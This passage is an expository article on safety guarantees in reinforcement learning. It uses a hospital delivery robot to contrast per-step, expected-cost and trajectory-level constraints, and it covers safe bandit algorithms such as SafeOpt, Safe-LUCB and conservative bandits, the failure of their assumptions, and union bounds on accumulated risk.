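# Per-step and trajectory-level safety guarantees in bandits and Markov decision processes

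## Policies, safety costs and two kinds of probability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions, observing the results and adjusting to the numerical rewards it receives. Safe reinforcement learning adds a numerical cost for danger or harm and a limit on that cost. Much of the theory consists of guarantees, which are theorems stating that a learning method stays within its limit with some stated probability. Some guarantees apply to each action and others to a whole run of actions. A system can produce unsafe runs even if each of its actions is acceptably safe.

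As an example, suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward along a corridor divided into 100 short stretches. At each step it drives one stretch, either slowly or fast. The reward is the number of seconds saved by driving fast. A step is unsafe if the robot comes within half a metre of a person. The safety cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. The cost of step h is c_h, and the total cost of the trip is C = c_1 + … + c_100.

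Researchers model such a trip as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (which stretch the robot is in, how fast it is moving, how far away the nearest person is), a set of actions (slow, fast), a reward, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The horizon H is the number of steps in one run, here 100. Some papers let the run go on forever and multiply the reward and cost of step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1, so that later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99 the weights add up to 100, which is comparable to the robot's 100-step trip.

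A policy π is a rule that gives an action for each state, or the probabilities with which to draw one. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) also allows policies with memory, which take earlier states and actions into account. The robot's policy could, for example, depend on how many unsafe steps it has taken so far. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one trip. Even under a fixed policy the trajectory is random, because people step out of doorways and wheels slip. Its probability is the chance of the starting state multiplied, for every step, by the chance that the policy picks that action and the chance that the action leads to the next state.

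A bandit is a simpler problem than an MDP because the learner's actions don't affect the situations it faces later. In each round, the learner picks an action and receives a reward and perhaps a cost. The robot's task would be a bandit if the robot came to a complete stop at the end of every stretch and people came and went regardless of its driving. But a real robot that leaves one stretch fast enters the next one fast, so its task requires an MDP.

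### Three kinds of limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven formulations of a safety constraint, which fall into three families. Six of them differ in whether the limit applies to each step or to an accumulated total, and in whether it must hold on average or with probability one. The seventh limits the probability that anything goes wrong during the run.

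A very common constraint limits the expected total cost:

E[C] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all trips the policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities, and d is the budget. With d = 0.5, the robot may average one unsafe step every two trips in the long run. An MDP with this type of limit is called a constrained MDP, or CMDP.

Another family makes a demand at every step, or with probability one:

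c_h ≤ ξ for every step h, with probability one

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) writes the same demand as s_t ∈ S_c for all t, meaning that the state must always lie in the safe set. For the robot, with ξ = 0, this means no unsafe step on any trip that has a non-zero chance of happening. A constraint that must hold with probability one is called "almost sure", and it can also apply to the total cost, as P(C ≤ d) = 1. A softer per-step constraint, E[c_h] ≤ ξ_h, limits only the average cost of each step. Since the robot's costs are 0 or 1, the average cost of step 40 is the probability that step 40 is unsafe, so this constraint allows step 40 to be unsafe with probability up to ξ_40.

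The last family limits the chance that the trajectory as a whole is unsafe:

P(trajectory unsafe) ≤ ε

It leaves open what makes a trajectory unsafe. In the version that Wachi and colleagues list, one visit to an unsafe state is enough. This is called a joint chance constraint because the condition covers all the steps together. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, count a trajectory as unsafe when its total discounted cost exceeds a threshold. In the robot example, we assume that one unsafe step makes the whole trip unsafe, and that ε is 1%. Labelling whole trajectories also covers cases where no single state need be unsafe by itself. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, give the example of a vehicle whose average speed over some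 period exceeds a limit.

When the tolerance is zero, the families of constraints are equivalent. A total cost that can never be negative and averages zero must be zero almost surely, so E[C] ≤ 0, P(C ≥ 1) ≤ 0 and "no unsafe step, ever" all admit the same policies. The families differ once the tolerance is positive. Suppose that under policy A, one trip in a hundred runs into a visiting school party and half of its steps are unsafe, while the other ninety-nine trips have no unsafe steps. Under policy B, every second trip has exactly one unsafe step. Both policies have an expected total cost of 0.5. If the unsafe steps are spread evenly along the corridor, both also have a 0.5% chance of an unsafe step at any given point, so a limit on the average cost of each step doesn't distinguish them either. The chance of a trip with at least one unsafe step is 1% under A and 50% under B. A budget of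 d = 0.5 therefore admits both policies, a trajectory limit of 1% admits only A, and an almost-sure ban on unsafe steps admits neither.

### Randomness and ignorance

All the probabilities so far describe events in the world, such as a person being in a doorway or a wheel slipping. The engineers do not know these probabilities and have to estimate them from trips. The estimates may be wrong, and the probability that they are wrong is of a different kind.

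The two kinds are usually called aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Badings and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car. If the same force is applied to the car twice, it will not reach quite the same speed, because of effects too complicated to model exactly. This uncertainty is aleatoric. If the engineers know only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, their uncertainty is epistemic, and they can reduce it by weighing the car more accurately. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that work on MDPs also calls the two kinds internal and parametric uncertainty, respectively. A learning robot combines them as epistemic uncertainty about aleatoric probabilities, since its engineers are unsure of the chance that someone steps out of a door.

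The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which normally counts as aleatoric, although anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the face better than chance. Similarly, a ceiling camera that sees round the corner would let the robot observe some of what had been chance. But the camera enlarges the state, which gives the engineers a new MDP and allows new policies. Machine-learning researchers also use each of the two words for several different mathematical quantities, as Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. Narrower definitions are enough for safety guarantees. Aleatoric risk, ε, is the probability of an unsafe outcome that would remain if the engineers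 knew the transition probabilities exactly. Epistemic confidence, 1 − δ, is the probability, over the data the learner collects, that its estimates are good enough for the guarantee to hold.

### One probability inside another

A complete guarantee for a trajectory limit needs both numbers, with one inside the other:

P_data [ P_trip(unsafe under π̂) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here π̂ is the policy the learner chose after seeing the data. The inner probability is over trips, which vary with people, doorways and wheels. The outer one is over data sets, because data from a different month might have led the engineers to a different policy. The formula means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the robot's chance of an unsafe trip is at most ε. The main theorem of Lu and Yi has the same form but uses different letters. Their δ is the permitted chance of violation, written ε here, and their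 ζ is the chance that the data produce a policy that exceeds it, written δ here.

The claim that a robot is "95% safe" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that one trip in twenty goes wrong, a rate the engineers know precisely. It could also mean that no trip goes wrong unless the engineers drew an unlucky data set, which happens one time in twenty, and that the failure rate in that case is unknown. For a single trip, considered before any data are collected, the two kinds of probability can be combined. Let δ be the chance that the data mislead and ε the chance of an unsafe trip when they don't. If we assume that misleading data always lead to an accident, the overall chance of an unsafe trip is at most δ + (1 − δ)ε, or 5.95% with δ = 5% and ε = 1%. This combined figure is less informative for a fleet, because chance events in the corridor affect trips separately, while a misleading data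 set affects every trip any robot makes with the resulting policy.

The inner statement can also come from one of the other families. With E[C] ≤ d inside, the guarantee is that the average cost is within budget with probability at least 1 − δ. The outer layer can vary too. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the transition probabilities as a random draw from a distribution of plausible worlds. It averages the return over trips within each world, then applies a risk measure, such as a chosen percentile, across worlds. This is similar to a confidence level, but the outer probability is over worlds that might be the real one, whereas δ is a probability over the data sets that one real world might have produced.

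More data can lower the outer number, δ, for the same bound on risk. Suppose that the engineers have fixed a policy and want to show that its chance p of an unsafe trip is at most 1%. They run N independent trips and see no unsafe step. If p were above 1%, the chance of this clean record would be below 0.99^N, which drops under 5% at N = 299 and under 1% at N = 459. So the engineers can claim that p ≤ 1% with δ = 5% after 299 clean trips, and with δ = 1% after 459. This is the zero-failure case of a test that *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies to policies whose inner workings the evaluator cannot see. In general, N clean trips give an upper bound on p of 1 − δ^(1/N).

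The extra 160 trips did not change p, because the robot is the same and people step out of doorways as often as before. The engineers could instead have kept δ at 5% and used the 459 clean trips to lower the upper bound on p to about 0.65%. They would then have known more about p without reducing it. Only a change to the policy or its surroundings can alter p.

The value of p depends on the environment as well as the policy. GS and colleagues ran one fixed policy for 10,000 simulated trips to a goal, and the total cost went over budget in 2.1% of them. With random sensor noise set to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, that share rose to 11.2%. A certificate for a quiet corridor therefore does not carry over to a crowded one.

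In the counting test, the engineers must fix the policy before the test trips begin, since a policy picked for its good record on certain trips will look better on those trips than it is. One of Lu and Yi's algorithms does this by testing the candidate policy on fresh trajectories, and it returns "unresolved" if the policy does not pass. Requiring a clean record is also strict, because a robot with p = 0.8% meets the 1% limit but has only about a 9% chance of getting through 299 trips without an unsafe step. A test that allows some failures needs more runs. To certify a limit of 5% at 90% confidence, GS and colleagues calculate 45 runs if none fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail.

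*SEVI* (2026) also separates the two kinds of uncertainty in measurements on physical robots. It trained a safety model on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 trajectories from one failure region of a USB task, then tested each version on the same 50 held-out trajectories. Epistemic uncertainty fell with each increase in data. The model separately outputs predicted risk, the likelihood of a future violation. A recovery mechanism that used both numbers had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than one that used risk alone, and 31.1% fewer than one that used uncertainty alone, which suggests that the two numbers measure different things.

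### During learning and after it

The policy in the counting test stayed fixed, but a learning robot changes its policy as it goes. If it makes 2,000 trips among real patients before the engineers settle on a final version, a guarantee about that version doesn't cover those trips. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) quotes a well-known definition of the field that requires safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" covers two very different guarantees, one for the trips made during learning and one for the trips made after deployment.

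Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take the stricter reading. If π_n is the policy that the robot uses in episode n (an episode is one run), they require the expected total cost of π_n to stay within d for every n, including the first. Their δ applies to the whole sequence, so with high probability all the policies are within budget together. Because the budget limits only the expected cost, a single episode may still contain unsafe steps.

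Lu and Yi's main theorem, by contrast, covers only the final policy. Their learner uses a generative model, which returns a random next state for any state and action on request. A simulator can do this, but a robot in a corridor cannot jump to an arbitrary state, so the theorem does not cover patients who meet the robot while it learns. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) separates two guarantees for the final policy. Relaxed feasibility lets the policy exceed the limit by a small amount, while strict feasibility does not.

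Few algorithms that limit expected total cost guarantee safety during learning. Wachi and colleagues list eighteen algorithms for this constraint that learn by interacting with their environment. Twelve have no theoretical safety guarantee, five have one that applies only after convergence, when the policy has stopped changing, and one, DOPE, has guarantees both during learning and after convergence. Most of the algorithms they list for almost-sure limits at each step have both guarantees. Learning offline, from a fixed set of existing data, avoids the problem in a sense because the learner never acts in the real environment, although someone had to collect the data there.

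Safety from the first trip also requires prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues assume that the engineers start with a rough model of the dynamics, a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that stays under the cost limit, with some margin, for all dynamics within that bound. For the hospital robot, that policy might be to crawl the length of the corridor. The engineers would need to have established from a simulator or old records that crawling is safe enough, because the learning algorithm cannot establish this on the first day.

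## What safe bandit algorithms promise

Safe bandit algorithms start with at least one action that the engineers know is safe, and add others as they gather evidence that those are safe too. In the bandit version of the hospital robot's task, the robot stops after every stretch. The algorithm picks a speed x for each stretch, then receives a reading y, the closest distance in metres between the robot and any person. Let f(x) be the average closest distance at speed x. The engineers don't know f, but they require f(x) ≥ h, with h = 0.50. Unlike a cost, f(x) is higher for safer speeds.

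### How the set of safe actions grows

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the SafeOpt algorithm, and later algorithms follow much the same steps. SafeOpt starts from a seed set of actions that the engineers vouch for. For the robot, this might be a single speed, 0.5 metres per second.

Next, SafeOpt uses the readings so far to compute an interval for f(x) at every speed x, from a lower bound ℓ_t(x) to an upper bound u_t(x). It uses Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth curve to noisy readings and gives a standard deviation at each point. The standard deviation is small near speeds the robot has tried and large far from them. The interval at each speed is the curve's value plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. A function called the kernel specifies how similar f should be at neighbouring speeds.

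SafeOpt then certifies a new speed x′ if some speed x that it has already certified satisfies

ℓ_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the two actions, and L is a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how steeply f can change. Suppose L = 0.4, so driving 1 metre per second faster reduces the average distance by at most 0.4 metres. If the lower bound at 0.5 metres per second is 0.62 metres, the rule allows speeds up to 0.8, because 0.62 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.50. A few runs at 0.8 might then raise the lower bound there to 0.56, which would allow speeds up to 0.95.

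The robot drives only at certified speeds. SafeOpt picks the speed with the widest interval among the certified speeds that could be best or whose measurement could enlarge the certified set. In the original version, f is both the quantity to maximise and the quantity to keep above the threshold. Later versions use a separate function for each.

The expansion can end well short of the full safe set. If two safe ranges of speed lie on either side of an unsafe one, the robot stays in the range where it started, even with perfect measurements. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best action it could have reached safely, which may be worse than the best safe action overall.

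### What the restriction costs

Under its assumptions, SafeOpt's main theorem guarantees that two conditions hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every action the algorithm plays satisfies f(x_t) ≥ h, and after a calculable number of rounds the algorithm can identify an action whose reward is within ε of the best reachable one. The number of rounds grows with the size of the reachable set and at least as fast as 1/ε². The theorem does not bound regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best safe action, so an algorithm could meet this guarantee and still spend many rounds on poor actions.

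*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) bounds the regret for a simpler class of functions. An action is now a vector x, which might list a speed and a following distance, and its expected loss is μᵀx for an unknown vector μ. The safety constraint is μᵀBx ≤ c, where the learner knows the matrix B and the limit c. The learner never observes the safety value, so it estimates μ from the losses and calculates safety from that estimate. It must also know a bound S on the length of μ, and the noise must be "sub-Gaussian", meaning that large errors are at most about as common as under a normal distribution of known spread.

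The Safe-LUCB algorithm has two phases. In the first, it plays random actions close enough to zero to be safe whatever μ is, which is possible because μ can be no longer than S. In the second, it keeps a confidence set of values of μ that fit the data, and permits an action only if it would be safe for every value in the set. Among the permitted actions, it picks the one with the lowest loss under the most favourable μ in the set.

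The pessimism adds a lot of regret when the best action lies close to the limit. The safety gap, c − μᵀBx*, is the slack that the best action leaves. If the gap is positive and the learner knows it, a first phase that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T brings the best action inside the permitted set. Regret then grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, as it does in a linear bandit without a safety constraint. If the gap is zero or unknown, Amani and colleagues prove only a regret bound that grows as T^(2/3). A first phase of T′ rounds adds regret proportional to T′ and leaves errors of about 1/√T′, which add about T/√T′ over the remaining rounds. These two terms balance when T′ is about T^(2/3), which gives the exponent in the bound. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

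Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, obtain expected regret of order √T·log T without knowing any such gap. Their problem is easier in one respect, because the mean reward is also the safety score, so the best action is also the safest and cannot be exactly at the threshold. Their algorithm, SEGE (Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation), starts from a baseline action whose mean reward is at least b_0, and the engineers set the threshold b below b_0. This margin lets SEGE explore by mixing a safe action with a random one in proportions 1 − ρ and ρ, where ρ is small enough that even the worst random action cannot pull the mean below b. In one simulation, b_0 was 2.24 and b was 80% of that, which allowed a random share of 22.4%. SEGE plays the action with the best current estimate only when it has explored enough and the lower bound for that action is at least b.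 Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, use the same kind of mixture to learn many related tasks at once.

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) gave the first regret bounds that grow more slowly than T for the more flexible functions that SafeOpt handles. It compares the learner only with actions that clear the safety threshold by some margin, which in effect builds a positive safety gap into the benchmark.

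A starting action that barely meets the cost limit leaves little room to explore. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0)², where r_0 and c_0 are the reward and cost of the known safe action and τ is the limit on cost. If r_0 is 0.5 and the slack, τ − c_0, is 0.01, the bound is 5,000 up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, this is half the maximum total reward in a run of 10,000 rounds with rewards of at most 1.

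### One event for all rounds

Khezeli and Bitar define safety stage by stage. If X_t is the action chosen at stage t, they require

P(mean reward of X_t ≥ b) ≥ 1 − δ at each stage t

The probability is over the noise in earlier readings and any random choices the algorithm makes, since these determine which action it picks. At most a share δ of the possible histories lead to an unsafe action at stage 40, and the same bound holds at stage 41. The definition doesn't require these to be the same histories at both stages. If they differ from stage to stage, a long run could be very likely to contain an unsafe action.

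SafeOpt and Safe-LUCB make a stronger promise, which in the robot's notation is

P(f(x_t) ≥ h for all t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ

The "for all t" is now inside the probability, so with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise, the algorithm never plays an action whose average is below the threshold, however long it runs.

This stronger promise rests on a time-uniform confidence set, a sequence of sets C_1, C_2, … that all contain the true parameter together with probability at least 1 − δ. If they do, every lower bound is correct and every certified action is safe on average. The probability that any certified action is unsafe on average is therefore at most δ, however many rounds the algorithm runs. Recent theorems have the same structure. For example, *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) proves that its algorithm is safe at every query with probability at least 1 − 3δ.

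Safe-LUCB and SEGE both use a 2011 theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári whose confidence guarantee holds for all rounds at once and for any rule that chooses actions from past data. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of covering the truth only at one sample size fixed in advance, so an algorithm that computes a new interval every round has many chances to produce a wrong one. The ordinary interval also assumes that the choice of what to measure does not depend on the readings, whereas a bandit algorithm uses earlier readings to pick each action.

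This requires a modestly wider confidence set. The noise term in the set's radius grows roughly as the square root of log t. In a simple case with δ = 5%, that term is about 27% larger at round 10,000 than at round 100. Without that growth, the hundredfold increase in data over the same period would shrink the set tenfold if the data were spread evenly over the actions.

SEGE uses the same theorem, so it is safer than its definition requires. If the risk it permits at each stage never exceeds δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every action in the run is safe on average. Khezeli and Bitar instead guarantee safety for the whole run by choosing stage risks that add up to δ, which is a stricter condition than their confidence set needs.

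### A safe average and an unsafe outcome

All these theorems concern f(x_t), the average result of the chosen action. Suppose that at the robot's chosen speed, its closest distance to a person on each stretch is normally distributed, with an average of 0.52 metres and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The threshold of 0.50 metres is a fifth of a standard deviation below the average, so the robot comes within half a metre of someone on about 42% of the stretches, and the guarantee still holds. More data would not lower that share. Lowering it to 1% would require an average distance of about 0.73 metres.

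Whether this matters depends on where the noise comes from. If the people stand still 0.52 metres away and a poor sensor misreads the distance, f(x) is the real distance and the robot never came too close. If the sensor is accurate and the people move about, the robot did come too close. The mathematics is the same in both cases. Sui and colleagues describe the aim in their medical example as a guarantee that no painful stimuli are applied, but their theorem supports this only if a given stimulus always has the same effect. Khezeli and Bitar interpret their constraint as a requirement on a patient's response to treatment, but it limits the expected response, and a treatment that is good on average can still harm some patients.

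Engineers can make the guarantee cover single outcomes by scoring each stretch 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. A threshold of 0.99 then limits the chance of an unsafe stretch to 1%. But each such score gives less information than a distance in metres. Without data from neighbouring speeds, a single speed would need the roughly 300 clean runs of the counting test.

### Conservative bandits

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, constrain a running total instead of each round. Their example is a company that wants to experiment with its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% behind the revenue that the existing site would have brought in. Let μ_0 be the mean reward of the default action, m_s the mean reward of the action chosen in round s, and α the tolerated loss. The constraint is

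m_1 + … + m_t ≥ (1 − α)μ_0·t for every round t

The difference between the two sides is a surplus that the learner can use to experiment. With μ_0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each round with the default action adds 0.05 to the surplus. An action with a mean of 0.2 reduces it by 0.25, so five default rounds offset one trial of that action. A per-round threshold of 0.45 would rule the action out.

Conservative UCB first finds the action that an ordinary bandit algorithm would choose. It then calculates a lower bound on the surplus that would remain after playing that action, and plays the default action instead if the bound is negative. With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds in every round. Over n rounds with K alternatives to the default, the regret is of order √(nK) + K/(αμ_0), apart from logarithmic factors. The second term is the extra regret due to the constraint, and extra regret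 of this order is provably unavoidable in the worst case, even if the company checks the total only at the end. A simpler plan is to play the default action until the surplus can cover any loss the ordinary algorithm might incur. In the worst case this multiplies the regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ_0), which is 20 in the example.

If every action has a mean of at least (1 − α)μ_0, the running total meets the constraint too, but the total can also meet it when some actions fall below that level. In 250 simulated runs, Khezeli and Bitar found that SEGE always stayed above the per-round threshold, while CLUCB, a conservative algorithm for linear bandits, fell below it early on. SEGE's regret grew faster at first because it could not use a surplus from earlier rounds to offset worse ones. The appropriate constraint depends on whether good rounds can make up for bad ones. They can for revenue,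 but a near miss in the corridor is just as dangerous after ten stretches that went well.

Wu and colleagues first state their constraint in terms of the rewards the learner actually receives, but they keep that form only for rewards set by an adversary. For random rewards, they use means instead. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, constrain received rewards in the random case as well, and their algorithm, GenCB, meets the constraint with certainty. It tries a new action only if the total reward would still be high enough after a reward of zero. With μ_0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it must play the default action nine times before it first tries a new one. If the new action gives a reward of 0, GenCB must play the default nine more times before trying another. If the reward is 1, GenCB can try new actions in the next two rounds, even if both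 give 0.

This guarantee has no failure probability δ because the safety check uses no estimates. The check requires only that rewards are never negative and that the default action yields a known constant reward, or one within a known positive range. GenCB's guarantee therefore covers the rewards actually received, not just their expected values, but it applies only to the running total, so a single round can still yield zero reward. The constraint adds only a constant to the expected regret, regardless of T.

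### When the assumptions fail

The δ in these theorems covers unlucky data but not false assumptions. If the engineers were wrong about the seed action, the first round may be unsafe. If safety gets worse faster than linearly as speed rises, Safe-LUCB can permit speeds that are too high. If the noise is more spread out than they assumed, every confidence interval is too narrow.

SafeOpt's most difficult assumption concerns the smoothness of f. Its theorem requires a numerical bound on the norm of f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions that the kernel generates. For common kernels, this norm roughly measures how much a function wiggles, with more weight on rapid wiggles. The bound helps determine how wide the intervals must be. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues say they know of no way to derive such a bound from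 realistic prior knowledge, except in trivial cases.

In practice, programmers have chosen the interval width by rule of thumb. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used SafeOpt to tune a quadrotor's controller. They set the intervals at plus or minus two standard deviations and dropped the Lipschitz constant, which they regarded as one more parameter to tune. SafeOpt's theorem no longer applied after these changes. They report no failures during the experiments, which is encouraging evidence about that one machine.

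Fiedler and colleagues tested the two-standard-deviation rule on 100 random functions, with 10,000 simulated data sets for each. On average, the band failed to contain the whole function in 27% of the data sets, but this rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. They also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function. With the same rule, 2,862 runs included an unsafe action. With a valid formula that used the true norm and δ = 1%, none did. When they entered a norm of 2.5 in that formula, well below the true value, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although δ = 1% should have meant about 100 at most.

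If the user enters a very large norm bound as a precaution, the intervals become so wide that no new action qualifies, and the algorithm cannot move beyond its seed set. It is also hard to know how large the bound needs to be. And if the kernel has the wrong length scale (the distance over which values of f stay similar), f may lie outside the function space, in which case no bound on its norm is valid. Trial and error doesn't solve these problems, because the trials themselves would have to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that as long as safety depends on a norm bound, nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice.

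*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) makes a deliberately high estimate of the norm from data, so the norm doesn't have to be guessed in advance, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. The algorithm still needs some assumptions, because a function may fluctuate between the points where it has been measured.

Fiedler and colleagues remove the norm from the safety check. Their algorithm, LoSBO, certifies a new action x′ from a single reading y at action x if

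y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is a bound on the size of the measurement error. If the robot reads 0.68 metres at some speed, with E = 0.10 and L = 0.4, LoSBO certifies speeds up to 0.2 metres per second faster. When the seed set, E and L are all correct, every action is safe on average with certainty, and a badly chosen kernel can only slow the learning down. In exchange, LoSBO comes with no proof that it finds the best reachable action, although it explored well in experiments.

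Engineers are more likely to know a maximum slope and a maximum sensor error than an RKHS norm, but they can get those two limits wrong too. Normally distributed errors, for example, have no maximum. If their standard deviation is 0.1 metres, about 16% of readings overstate the average distance by more than E = 0.10, and any of those readings could lead the algorithm to certify a speed that is too fast.

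## How small risks add up over many steps

Suppose the hospital robot has finished learning, and the engineers know that the chance of an unsafe stretch at its chosen speed is exactly 0.1%. Each stretch is very safe, but a trip is less safe because it has 100 stretches, and a longer route might have 1,000.

### The union bound

The usual way to get from the risk of a step to the risk of a trip is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. If A_h is the event that step h is unsafe, then

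P(A_1 or A_2 or … or A_H) ≤ P(A_1) + P(A_2) + … + P(A_H)

The chance that a trip has at least one unsafe step is at most the sum of each step's chance of being unsafe. To derive this bound, let C be the number of unsafe steps in a trip, and let U be 1 if C is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. U never exceeds C, so the average of U cannot exceed the average of C. The average of U is the chance of an unsafe trip, and the average of C is the sum of the step probabilities. The bound holds however the steps are related.

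Wachi and colleagues bound the probability that a trajectory is unsafe by its expected number of unsafe states. A limit on expected total cost therefore always implies a limit on trajectory risk, although often a weak one. A budget of d = 0.5 unsafe steps per trip guarantees only that at most half of all trips are unsafe. To guarantee at most 1% in this way, the engineers would have to cut the budget to 0.01.

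If the steps fail independently, each with probability p, the exact risk is easy to calculate. A safe trip needs H safe steps in a row, which has probability (1 − p)^H, so the chance of an unsafe trip is 1 − (1 − p)^H. For p = 0.001 the two formulas give:

| Steps in the trip | Exact risk if steps are independent | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.996% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% |
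| 10,000 | 99.995% | 100% |

The union bound is almost exact when the total risk is small, because two independent failures rarely occur in the same trajectory. It becomes loose only when the risk is far too high for most purposes. To keep the total risk to 1% over 1,000 steps, the union bound requires a risk of 0.00001 per step, and the exact formula allows only slightly more, 0.00001005. Under either formula, a per-step risk of 0.001 would have to fall by a factor of about 100.

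The bound also simplifies computation. Dynamic programming, the standard method for solving MDPs, works backwards from the last step and relies on rewards and costs that add up over the steps. The chance of at least one failure does not add up in this way, as Ono, Pavone and colleagues point out in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*. Replacing that chance with the sum of the step risks lets a planner use dynamic programming, and the sum never underestimates the chance of failure.

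### What the step risks leave open

Real steps are rarely independent. If we know only that each of the H steps has risk p, the risk of the whole trip could be anywhere from p to Hp, or to 1 if Hp is larger than 1. It can't be below p, because a trip is unsafe if any of its steps is unsafe.

Both ends of the range are possible. Suppose that a cable in the robot's distance sensor is loose on one trip in 1,000. Every stretch is unsafe when the cable is loose, and none is otherwise. Each stretch then has a risk of 0.1%, and so does the whole trip, whether it has 100 stretches or 1,000.

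Now suppose the cable is sound, but on one trip in ten a porter's trolley cuts across the robot's path once, with equal probability at each of the 100 stretches. Each stretch again has a risk of 0.1%, but the trip has a risk of 10%. On a route of 1,000 stretches, the same risk per stretch could mean that a trolley crosses exactly once on every trip, and then no trip is safe.

The difference comes from how the unsafe steps cluster, and an exact formula captures this:

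P(unsafe trip) = E[C] / (average number of unsafe steps on an unsafe trip)

The risk of an unsafe trip is the expected number of unsafe steps per trip divided by the average number in an unsafe trip. The expected number is 0.1 in both examples. With the loose cable, an unsafe trip has 100 unsafe steps, so the risk is 0.1%, while with the trolley it has one, so the risk is 10%. The union bound in effect sets this average to 1.

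Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, calculate how conservative a planner is when it keeps the sum of N individual risks at a limit Δ. The true risk is Δ if the failures never coincide, but only Δ/N if they have equal risks and always coincide. In the second case, a planner with a 1% limit and 100 constraints would run a risk of 0.01%. If the failures are independent, the true risk falls below the limit by an amount of order Δ², so a 1% limit gives a true risk of about 0.99%.

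Ono and colleagues argue that most practical problems are close to the case where failures never coincide, because a vehicle can't hit two separate obstacles at once and a collision at one time step doesn't usually imply collisions at others. This is reasonable when a crash ends the run, but less so for the hospital robot, whose unsafe steps are near misses. If a patient walks beside the robot for ten stretches, that one encounter counts as ten unsafe steps, and the union bound can be ten times too high.

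This double counting disappears if we count only the first unsafe step of each trip. A trip has at most one first unsafe step, so the probabilities that it comes at step 1, step 2 and so on add up exactly to the risk of the trip. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) uses this to avoid Boole's inequality. The controller then has to record whether the trip has been safe so far, because it can't work this out from the current position alone.

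*Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2019) presents a method for keeping robots apart when their sensors and movements are uncertain. The method limits the chance of a collision for each pair of robots at each time step. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), a machine-learning conference, one reviewer objected that the paper did not discuss the risk over a full trajectory. The reviewer expected such systems to be brittle in the long run, because the probability of collision would tend to 1 as conflicts between robots accumulated. The meta-review also lists this concern, although all the reviewers recommended acceptance.

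The reviewer's conclusion is right under a condition that the review leaves out. Let q_h be the chance that step h is unsafe given that every earlier step was safe. The risk of the run is then exactly

1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)…(1 − q_H)

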